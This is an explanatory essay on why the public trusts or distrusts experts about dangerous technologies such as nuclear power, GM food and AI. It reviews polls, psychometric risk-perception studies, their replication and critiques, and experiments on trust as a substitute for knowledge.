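# Why the public defers to or distrusts experts on dangerous new technologies such as AI

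## What deferring to experts and distrusting them mean

Research on public trust in experts is about how people decide whom to believe about dangers they cannot check themselves. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists began studying the subject in earnest in the 1970s, when the disputed technology was nuclear power, and have since studied it for genetically modified food and artificial intelligence. The situation has stayed much the same. A company or government agency says that a reactor, a crop or an AI model is safe enough to use, and people who cannot inspect it either trust the statement, ask for someone else to check, or refuse the technology.

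Someone who reads that a new AI model has passed its developer's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, cannot rerun the tests and would not know a thorough one from a feeble one. She can still judge the people making the claim. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how novices should choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) distinguishes an expert's esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot establish, from exoteric ones, which an outsider can check now or later. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric. Goldman argues that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert has good ones. He is disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman suggests five sources for the novice's reasons: how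 well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials each holds, what interests or biases might sway them, and how often they have been right before.

All of these are unreliable guides to a new technology. Track records are short, and nobody has one for systems more capable than any yet built. Someone may argue fluently because they know the subject or because they were coached, as Goldman concedes. The number of people who agree can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word, just as a hundred engineers add nothing to a laboratory's internal report if they all took their view from it. Interests are probably the easiest to spot, since everyone knows a company wants to sell its product.

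Still, outsiders can sometimes spot experts' mistakes. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* recounts the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The farmers could not assess what government scientists told them about radiation, but they could see that the scientists misunderstood sheep and the local land, and that the official predictions failed, at ruinous cost to the farms. They came to doubt the scientists' other claims too.

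### Four stances

Suppose a pollster asks four imaginary people, "Do you trust experts to keep AI safe?"

When an AI company announces that its model has passed its safety tests, Marta supposes the company knows what it is doing, and she would think a government inspector a waste of money. Her stance is **complacent deference**, which means accepting what those in charge say about safety without checking it or wanting anyone else to check it.

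Colin also says yes. He thinks the engineers are competent and mostly honest, and he uses the model at work. But he suspects that a firm with a launch date searches less thoroughly for problems, and he would like outsiders to repeat the tests. This is **critical trust**, which means relying on experts or institutions while staying sceptical of them and wanting their claims tested.

Dipa says no, because the word "experts" makes her think of company executives. She wants a law requiring companies to submit to independent testing, even if it slows progress. This is a **demand for oversight**, which means support for binding rules, independent testing or limits on how fast a technology advances.

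Walter also says no. He does not want AI in schools, hospitals or anywhere else, and a certificate from the best laboratory in the world would not change his mind. His position is **rejection**, which means opposing a technology no matter how it is overseen.

The pollster writes down "50 percent trust experts". This groups Colin with Marta, though he would side with Dipa in a vote about testing, and Dipa with Walter, though she might happily use AI once her law had passed. To tell all four apart, the pollster would also need to ask whether anyone outside the company should check the technology, and whether the respondent would accept it if it passed the check.

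Some of these categories overlap. Critical trust is a way of regarding experts and demand for oversight is a position on policy, so one person can hold both, as Colin probably does. Walter wants a ban but might vote for Dipa's law as the next best thing, so a majority for regulation can include people whom no regulation would satisfy.

Researchers have long criticised yes-or-no questions about trust. *Critical trust* (Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2004) found that people's ideas about safety regulators were ambiguous and often contradictory, so a choice between trusting and not trusting could not capture them. The best-known survey question on general trust asks whether "most people can be trusted" or one "can't be too careful". *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of ways to measure trust, notes the criticism that this question is too generic and allows only two answers about something that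 varies by degree. More in Common, a British research group, found that 34 percent of Britons trust science "a lot", down from 63 percent in 2020. Yet even in its most distrustful segment of the public, only 30 percent have little or no trust in science. Much of the change was from strong trust to qualified trust, which a yes-or-no question would have missed.

Pollsters often blur oversight and rejection in the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That condition makes this a drastic demand for oversight, although it sounds like rejection. No one knows how many of the 30 percent would still object after a satisfactory evaluation.

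### Whom or what people trust

Dipa's "no" depended on whom she had in mind. For AI, there are at least five candidates: academic scientists, the leaders of AI companies, independent evaluators who test models, government regulators, and the AI system itself.

People trust scientists less when they are told that government or industry funds them. In British survey data from the dispute over genetically modified food, reported by Taylor-Gooby, 69 percent trusted scientists to tell the truth. But distrust exceeded trust by 27 percentage points for government-funded scientists and by 33 points for industry-funded ones. Americans make a similar distinction on AI. When Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it, 48 percent chose independent experts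 and 21 percent chose AI companies.

Trust in the system itself is more like trust in an instrument than trust in a person. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March how much of the time people think they can trust the information AI generates. This question is about accuracy, so someone who answers "hardly ever" may still believe that the company is honest and the regulator is doing its job. Two respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) differed on how far they would rely on AI. One wrote, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute", which rejects the tool for a particular job but falls well short of opposing the technology. Another warned against blind reliance but would use its output to catch points that people had overlooked.

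These kinds of trust affect one another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a "trust transfer" between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use. So a low trust score for an AI system may partly reflect distrust of the local government that uses it.

Even a survey that specifies who is being trusted may measure only a small part of that trust. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a survey experiment on generative AI, measured trust in regulators by asking whether people felt comfortable entrusting data about their AI use to the central government. It rightly describes this measure as narrow. A person might think the regulator is competent to test models but not want it to read her chat history. Survey methodologists call this issue construct validity, which the King's College London briefing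 *Measuring trust in social surveys* defines as how well an instrument measures the concept it is meant to measure.

### Warnings and reassurances

When experts offer reassurance about a technology, people who defer to them will want to carry on, while people who distrust them will be cautious. But if the experts issue a warning, deferring to them means wanting to slow down, so trust doesn't always make people relaxed about a technology, nor distrust make them cautious.

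By the autumn of 2026, people in authority disagreed about whether to slow the development of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of handing China an advantage. An American who deferred to authority could therefore favour either slowing down or pressing on, depending on whether they took the word of the executives or the president.

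Distrust can also lead people to want different policies. Someone who distrusts AI executives may think they are hiding dangers and want inspectors. Someone else who distrusts them just as much may think they are inventing dangers, to make their products sound powerful or to burden smaller rivals with rules, and want to be left alone. Someone's distrust of a speaker is therefore little guide to the policy they want unless we know what the speaker said. Goldman's point about interests can support either trust or distrust here too. People ordinarily give more credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. A company asking for limits on its own business seems to be making such a statement, but only to those who believe the limits would really hurt it.

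Two overall percentages from a poll can't show how distrust and caution are related. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards. At least 60 percent must hold both views. But the totals could be the same if everyone who trusts the leaders also supported the standards, in which case distrust would not have produced the support. Researchers need to know how each person answered both questions, and then whether one view causes the other.

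### What each kind of evidence can show

A **poll** estimates how many people would give a particular answer to a particular wording of a question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.48 percentage points. If the pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin is wider for subgroups. For example, 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63 percent of heavy users. The survey included only 253 non-users and 483 heavy users, so the margin of error on that eight-point gap is roughly nine points, and the gap could be due to chance.

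A **correlation** measures how closely two sets of answers move together, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Annenberg asked many of the same people the same question about AI's likely effect on the country twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, which means people were fairly consistent but many changed their answers.

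The **standard deviation** measures spread and is roughly the typical distance from the average. Four people who rate a danger 3, 3, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Ratings of 1, 1, 7 and 7 have the same average but a standard deviation of 3. The variance is the standard deviation squared, and **variance explained** is the share of it that researchers can account for with the factors they use to predict the answers. With one predictor, this share equals the correlation squared, so Annenberg's correlation of 0.64 explains about 41 percent of the variance. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in attitude research, explains 9 percent.

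Most survey studies use several predictors at once and report a **standardised coefficient** for each, which is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when that predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others are held fixed. If the coefficient for worry about AI is 0.3 and support for regulation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a person who is one standard deviation more worried than another will on average score 0.45 points higher on support, provided the two match on everything else in the model. Researchers can only hold fixed what they measured, so other differences between people could explain some of the gap. The coefficient also doesn't establish the direction of cause. Trust in a regulator may make a technology seem safe, or people who already like the technology may be more inclined to trust its regulator.

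A **randomised experiment** deals with this by randomly assigning what each respondent sees. If half the respondents read a safety claim from a university scientist, the other half read the identical claim from a company scientist, and their responses differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference. A **conjoint experiment** estimates the effects of several features at once by asking people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of imaginary AI regulations each. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect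 of either other feature. This figure somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time.

This precision requires an artificial setting. Nobody in the experiment lost a job or a useful product by choosing safety, and real laws have more than three features. Experiments also include comparisons that are not randomized. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety among people who see AI as risky, but they did not assign people that view, so this finding is a correlation.

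**Case histories**, such as those of nuclear power and genetically modified food, are more realistic than experiments because they involve actual accidents, actual money, and decades in which opinion could change. But many things changed at once, so their effects are hard to separate. British distrust of official food science, for example, followed the cattle disease BSE, whose significance the government at first played down, and we can't observe how modified crops would have fared without BSE.

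To collect **hazard ratings**, the oldest of these methods in this field, researchers ask people to score many dangers, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how frightening or familiar each one is. They usually average the scores for each hazard and look for patterns across the list. A pattern across hazards may not hold across people. For example, even if people most want regulation of the dangers they find most frightening, the most frightened people may not be the ones who most want regulation.

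## Hazard-rating studies: dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk the public would accept from a technology by looking at the risks people already lived with. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*). His method assumed that society had already reached roughly the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues doubted this, so in *How safe is safe enough* (1978) they asked people directly.

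Their study founded the **psychometric paradigm**, in which researchers collect hazard ratings and look for the few dimensions that underlie them. The popular idea that people fear a technology when it is dreadful and unfamiliar also comes from this study. That idea explains fairly well why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but much less well why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does.

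### From 270 averages to two dimensions

The participants in 1978 were 76 members and members' husbands from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, food colouring, surgery and nuclear power. Some scored each item's benefit to society and the others scored its risk of death. They gave the lowest item 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky as the lowest item. The risk score measures **risk perception**, a person's own judgement of how dangerous something is. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. For example, they rated whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large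 numbers, and whether people can think about it fairly calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

Averaging the ratings over people left 270 numbers, nine for each hazard. Many of the scales were correlated. Risks rated as voluntary, for instance, were usually also rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis uses this overlap to find a weighted sum of the nine scales that reproduces as much of their variation as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that reproduces as much as possible of what remains. These sums are called factors, and a scale's correlation with a factor is its loading. The squares of a scale's two loadings add up to the share of its variance that the two factors account for. In 1978 the dread scale had loadings of 0.67 and 0.60, so the factors accounted for about 81 percent of its variance (0.67² + 0.60² ≈ 0.81). They accounted for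 80 percent of the variance over all nine scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with Americans in 2013 and printed the loadings from both studies in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016). In the table below, a positive number means that hazards with the quality on the left tend to score high on that factor.

| Quality of the hazard | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
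|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed in effect | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
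| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The calculation produces only numbers, so researchers have to name the factors themselves. In 1978 Fischhoff and his colleagues called the second factor "severity", which was reasonable because fatality dominated it and the feeling of dread belonged about equally to both factors. The tidier version in the textbooks came from later studies, including Paul Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*. In that version, **dread** is the degree to which people feel a hazard is catastrophic, fatal, frightening and hard to control, and **unknown risk** is the degree to which they feel it is new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. The 2013 loadings fit these definitions better than the 1978 ones do.

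### Nuclear power and the wish for regulation

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared the League members with students, members of a business and professional club, and risk experts. All four groups gave broadly similar ratings on the nine scales, and they put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every one. People saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful.

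League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the club members ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, but the experts ranked them seventh. The experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing, and their scores had no relation to any of the nine qualities. The laypeople's scores reflected more than annual deaths. When asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official reactor safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

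Dread predicted what people wanted done about a hazard better than unfamiliarity did. Slovic and his colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. Environmental hazards show much the same pattern. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, had 125 people from the Pittsburgh area rate 83 hazards, from golf courses to leaking fuel tanks. Six factors explained 76 percent of the variance in average ratings of how lenient or strict current rules were. People wanted tighter rules where they saw more harm to nature or to humans and less benefit, but how well scientists understood the hazard made practically no difference.

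Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to which hazards worry people. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, at a given level of dread, hazards higher on the unknown dimension seemed *less* risky, probably because of the kinds of hazards that score high on it. Their participants thought people exposed to food colouring knew little about its dangers, but also thought it posed very little danger, whereas the dangers of handguns are well known. Newness did raise perceived risk when the other eight scales were held fixed, but a model with only 30 hazards can't reliably separate the effects of nine overlapping predictors.

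Unfamiliarity seems to matter more when something goes wrong. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and his colleagues asked 78 students how far they would take an accident that killed one or two people as a warning that worse might follow. The average answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a small failure in a technology that they think nobody understands can look like the first sign of a disaster. This is how the researchers explain the enormous reaction to the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

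### What survived replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 75 Americans recruited online to rate the original 30 hazards. The order of the hazards had changed little in 35 years. The rank correlation with the 1978 study was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, and two factors again accounted for most of the variance in the nine scales (84 percent).

Ratings of nuclear power changed the most. In 1978 it was an extreme case on both dimensions, but by 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on unknown risk. Participants still dreaded it, rating its capacity to kill many people at once at an average of 5.97 out of 7. A technology can apparently become familiar without becoming much less frightening. The comparison is rough, though, because the earlier study surveyed League members in Oregon and the later one surveyed online workers across the country, and both samples were too small to test the shift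 statistically.

One result that is important for drawing policy conclusions from people's fears failed to replicate. In 1978, the hazards that people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two halves of the sample. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 hazards. People rated handguns the riskiest hazard but on average wanted them about as safe as they already were, while some wanted skiing to be 12 times safer.

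Americans may really have come to accept the risks they fear. By 2013 they called 66 percent of current risks acceptable, compared with 40 percent in 1978, and many of the activities had become safer. But the question may also have measured acceptance poorly. Fox-Glassman and Weber noticed in a pilot that people found it taxing, and participants agreed with one another less on this question than on risk or benefit. Averaging could also have hidden disagreement, for example about handguns, on which some participants probably had strong views. If one person wants handguns four times safer and another would accept them four times riskier, the kind of average used here is exactly 1, the same as if both were satisfied with the current risk.

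The qualities don't always group into the same dimensions. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, with the same nine qualities. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together for all four, as did ratings of being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four. Each of these analyses compared different people's ratings of one item, while the 1978 analysis compared ratings across 30 items, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The newer results do suggest that feeling unable to control a risk and being frightened by it are separate judgments that correlate when researchers compare items as different as nuclear power and bicycles.

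### The averaging objection

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the paradigm's most persistent critic. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained, that novelty carries little weight, and that dread is a weak predictor that researchers have measured badly. He gives little weight to replications because, in his view, nearly all of them use the same misleading method.

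He objects to averaging ratings across people before looking for relationships. To see what this does, suppose the four people from the imaginary poll on AI safety each rate three hazards from 1 to 7, for how much they dread them and how strictly they want them regulated. As before, Colin and Dipa want someone to check, and Marta and Walter see no point in it. Walter and Dipa are more fearful than the other two. Each cell gives the dread rating first, then the strictness wanted.

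| | Bicycles | Airliners | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Colin | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Walter | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Dipa | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

A researcher who uses only the averages in the bottom row finds a correlation of 1 between dread and the wish for regulation, so dread explains 100 percent of the variance. If she uses the 12 individual pairs of ratings instead, the correlation is 0.73 and dread explains 53 percent. If she uses only the reactor column, to find out which of the four people want reactors strictly regulated, the correlation is zero. Marta and Colin dread reactors equally but disagree about the rules, as do Walter and Dipa, and the averages cancelled those disagreements out.

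Real data show a similar pattern. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed ratings from 95 laypeople and found that average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk across the 30 hazards. Across people judging a single hazard, the correlation was typically 0.19, or less than 4 percent of the variance. For nuclear power, the paradigm's standard example, it was 0.24. Sjöberg used all nine scales to predict individuals' risk ratings for each of 36 hazards. Willis and colleagues report that he explained 22 percent of the variance on average and at most 43 percent. He later explained 28 percent for nuclear waste after adding a factor for risks that seem unnatural or immoral.

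The paradigm's defenders have a good reply, which the rows of the same invented table illustrate. Each of the four people wants stricter rules for whichever hazard he or she dreads more, so the zero in the reactor column is not evidence that individuals ignore dread. Sjöberg wrote that the paradigm's impressive fit was "really mostly a function of aggregation", but the studies he was comparing differed in two ways. The early ones averaged answers across people and compared hazards, while the critical ones used individual answers and compared people.

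In a second study, 30 people each rated 34 environmental hazards, which let Willis and colleagues separate the effect of averaging from the effect of comparing people instead of hazards. With averaged ratings, three factors explained 81 percent of the differences in rated risk between hazards. When they still compared hazards but analysed each person's ratings separately, the figure fell to 62 percent on average because the ratings were no longer averaged. When they took one hazard at a time and compared the people judging it, the figure fell to 48 percent. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, also accept that averaging inflates the relationships and that earlier critics had changed the question along with the method. In an earlier version of their work, ratings from Chile showed a pattern very similar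 to the American one.

The 48 percent slightly overstates how much the paradigm explains. With three predictors and about 30 people, chance alone would produce about 10 percent, and unlike Sjöberg's figures, the 48 percent was not corrected for this. The participants were also unusually well educated, which may have made their answers more consistent.

Comparing people might understate the role of dread for other reasons too. Slovic and his colleagues point out that careless answers and different habits in using a scale distort individual ratings but tend to cancel out in averages. And if everyone in the sample dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some of them think it riskier than others do. For a 1982 study, Gardner and colleagues addressed this last problem by recruiting people likely to disagree, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers.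 Among the 367 participants, the perceived risk of nuclear power had a correlation of 0.44 with dread and 0.63 with catastrophic potential.

I think Sjöberg is right about the size of the gap but wrong about its main lesson. People use something like dread to judge which hazards are more dangerous. How much of their disagreement about a single hazard it explains depends on who is in the sample, but in most samples it explains less than half.

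### Where artificial intelligence fits

No hazard list included AI in 1978. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the traditional nine scales. This is by far the widest test of the two dimensions, and it somewhat weakens the case for them. Two components still account for almost 80 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that comes from the first, which correlates 0.82 with perceived risk. The second adds only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to those exposed, which should define the second component, relate at least as strongly to the first. Across a thousand hazards, people mostly seem to have one broad sense of how bad something is, plus several smaller considerations.

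The nine scales predicted 82 percent of the variance in average risk ratings. Hussain and colleagues also tried a different predictor, built from the first words people say when given a cue word. It predicted 75 percent by itself, and the two together predicted 91 percent. Evidently, some of what makes a thing sound risky lies in associations that the 1970s questionnaires did not measure. For AI, those associations might include films about murderous computers as well as anything people know about the technology.

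A single point on a map of hazards is a crude way to represent AI. Slovic and his colleagues worried about this with railways, since a derailment in a tunnel and a collision at a crossing have different causes, yet "railroads" is plotted as one point. "Artificial intelligence" covers a chatbot that drafts emails, a system that ranks job applicants and a model that might help someone make a weapon. People can decide whether to use the chatbot, but they have no say in whether a company trains the more dangerous model, and they are exposed to its risks either way. In the surveys on COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, control and voluntariness separated from dread in two of the four cases. The same could happen with AI, since someone who chooses to use a chatbot may still dread what a more powerful model could do.

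If AI follows the pattern of nuclear power, daily use will make it familiar but do little to reduce the fear of catastrophe. The accident study suggests that an AI failure that hurts hardly anyone could still badly alarm the public if it seemed to show that the developers did not understand their own system.

The old contrast between experts and the public is harder to apply to AI. In the 1970s, experts could rank X-rays as riskier than nuclear power because they had figures for annual deaths. Nobody has such figures for AI systems more capable than today's, so AI researchers judge those systems in a way that is closer to how laypeople judge risk. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* disputes the contrast itself. According to Sjöberg, experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing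 to be drastically smaller. The heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that exception, unless they had other motives.

Two correlations that get little attention are probably the most useful figures in this literature for policy. In ratings from 95 laypeople, the average perceived risk of a hazard correlated 0.81 with the average desire to reduce that risk. Among people judging the same hazard, the typical correlation was 0.43. This was much higher than the correlation for dread, and the relationship held for nearly every hazard, including nuclear power (0.58) and bicycles (0.48). Someone who thinks a technology is riskier than her neighbour does will therefore usually want more done about it. But a correlation of 0.43 means that perceived risk accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in how much people want a risk reduced, and people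 who want it reduced might prefer to leave that to the company rather than the government. If the public dreads AI more than power tools, a legislator can reasonably expect rules on AI to be more popular than rules on power tools, but she can't tell from the ratings which of her constituents will support them.

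## Studies of trust as a substitute for knowledge

Two people who dread a meltdown equally can still disagree about how risky a reactor is, because one thinks the plant's inspectors are competent and the other thinks they are useless. Ratings of dread don't capture this disagreement, so psychologists also ask people how far they trust whoever manages a hazard. People who trust the managers usually see less risk.

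Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, argued that trust in the authorities responsible for a hazard should affect how dangerous people think it is only when they know little about it. Someone who cycles to work has her own reasons for thinking bicycles safe or dangerous, so her opinion of transport officials hardly matters. She has no such experience of pesticides, so she uses her trust in the officials who license them as a substitute for knowledge. The idea seems to fit AI well, since almost nobody can examine the most powerful models, but a much larger replication found the opposite.

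### The original study and its replication

Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 American students about 25 hazardous technologies and activities. For each one, the students rated its risks and benefits to American society, how much they knew about those risks and benefits, and their confidence in the authorities regulating it. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit for hazards the students felt they knew little about, but not significantly for those they felt they knew well. Siegrist and Cvetkovich inferred that laypeople rely on trust when they lack knowledge.

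The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar hazards is weaker than it sounds. With 91 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the lack of significant correlations for familiar hazards doesn't rule out modest ones. To show that knowledge makes a difference, researchers need to test whether the link between trust and risk changes as knowledge rises, with enough data to detect a small change.

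Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, did this with 1,070 people. Of these, 446 were Americans recruited online, and the rest were students in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants rated the original 25 hazards and eight more, using nearly the same questions. Pauer and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, putting the plan on record beforehand so that they could not pick a more flattering one after seeing the results.

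The basic link between trust and perceived risk remained. When people had more confidence in the authorities for one hazard than they usually had, they tended to see slightly less risk in it than they usually saw, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16. People who were more trusting on average also saw less risk on average, with a correlation of −0.22, or about 5 percent of the variance. Trust is therefore a fairly small part of risk perception. Which hazard people were rating accounted for 29 percent of the variance in perceived risk, and their general tendency to give high or low ratings accounted for 16 percent.

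The results did not support the claim about knowledge. For perceived risk, the coefficient for trust was −0.15 when people felt they knew little about a hazard (one standard deviation below average) and −0.18 when they felt they knew a lot, so trust mattered slightly more when people felt informed. For perceived benefit, the coefficients were 0.16 and 0.17, too close to tell apart. The reversal for risk persisted when Pauer and colleagues used only the original 25 hazards, and when they used the original study's statistical method.

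They suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that people may have changed since 2000, when they could not look up a hazard online in a few seconds. A single study from 2022 isn't enough to tell which is right. The reversal is also a poor basis for a new theory, since the difference between −0.15 and −0.18 is real but of little practical importance. The safest conclusion is that trust is associated with lower perceived risk whether or not people feel informed.

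Both studies also measured how informed people felt, not how informed they were. Pauer and colleagues' participants rated their knowledge of social media at 5.69 out of 7, higher than for anything except smoking, but their confidence in its regulators averaged only 2.77. They had used social media constantly, but using it teaches people little about how it affects a country. The study did not cover AI, but daily users of chatbots could easily feel informed about AI in the same way.

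Pauer and colleagues then looked at factors other than knowledge, and found some signs that trust matters more when people have less personal control. The coefficient for trust was −0.13 when people had less control over a hazard than usual and −0.10 when they had more. For hazards that people met often, the coefficients were further apart, at −0.27 and −0.20. This makes sense if people who can't protect themselves depend on others to do it. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a theoretical article, similarly distinguishes risks that people manage themselves from those for which they must rely on employers, regulators or technological systems.

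This result is weak evidence about AI, even though outsiders have no control over what a company trains. Pauer and colleagues had not planned the analysis in any detail, and they rightly call it exploratory. It also doesn't support extending the result to an AI catastrophe, which nobody has experienced, because the coefficient for hazards that people rarely met was −0.17 whether they had much control or little.

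Trust doesn't always go with feeling safe, either. In *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, residents who trusted their local government saw less risk of flooding in their municipality (a coefficient of −0.41), while those who trusted emergency volunteers saw slightly more (0.16). Trusted people can warn as well as reassure, so an average over 33 hazards may combine cases where trust goes with lower perceived risk and cases where it goes with higher.

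### Shared values and past performance

Both studies measured "confidence in the authorities", a phrase that covers two attitudes that the psychologist Timothy Earle and his colleagues distinguish. **Social trust** is a willingness to rely on those who manage a hazard because of their perceived intentions and values. **Confidence** is an expectation that things will go as they should because they have done so before. A patient might have confidence in a surgeon with excellent survival rates even if she suspects him of caring only about money. She might also trust a newly qualified doctor who clearly shares her goals but has no track record yet.

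In Earle's account, social trust comes from value similarity. People judge, usually without much deliberation, whether the person in charge shares their goals for the problem at hand and would accept the same means. If so, they can expect her to decide roughly as they would if they had her expertise. Suppose one person wants AI companies to avoid accidents above all, and another wants cheap medical advice to reach everyone soon. They may hear the same speech by an executive and disagree about whether to trust him, even if they agree on how competent he is.

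Most evidence that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge came from questionnaires until Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the idea with an experiment. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin. Each student had two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. A computer generated the advice by adding random errors to the true figure, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of that figure for the better adviser and 20 percent for the worse. For the first 16 activities, but not the next 16, the students saw the true figure after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was better.

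The experimenters varied value similarity separately. Each student had said whether she agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". A short text showed that one adviser had given the same five answers as the student and the other the opposite five.

Twyman and colleagues measured how much the students actually relied on each adviser by dividing the distance between a student's estimate and the worse adviser's figure by the sum of the estimate's distances from both advisers' figures. If the worse adviser says 10 deaths per million, the better one says 20 and the student says 16, the score is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6. A score of 0.5 means equal reliance on both.

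The average scores were 0.61 when the government adviser was more accurate and 0.58 when the consumer adviser was. Independently of accuracy, students also relied more on advisers who shared their values. Both effects are causal because the experimenters assigned the values and the errors. An adviser whose errors are four times as large as the other's should get a sixteenth of the weight, so a student who knew the size of the errors would have scored about 0.94. The students made surprisingly little use of a clear track record, and they gave some weight to opinions about money and politics that had no bearing on the dangers of hang-gliding.

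A technology without a track record can't earn confidence in Earle's sense, so its developers have to earn social trust. An AI company may have a record of keeping promises and fixing faults in its earlier models, but that record supports confidence in the next model only to the extent that it resembles the earlier ones. Social trust requires no track record, but it is also easier to win without deserving it, because a company can profess whatever values its audience holds.

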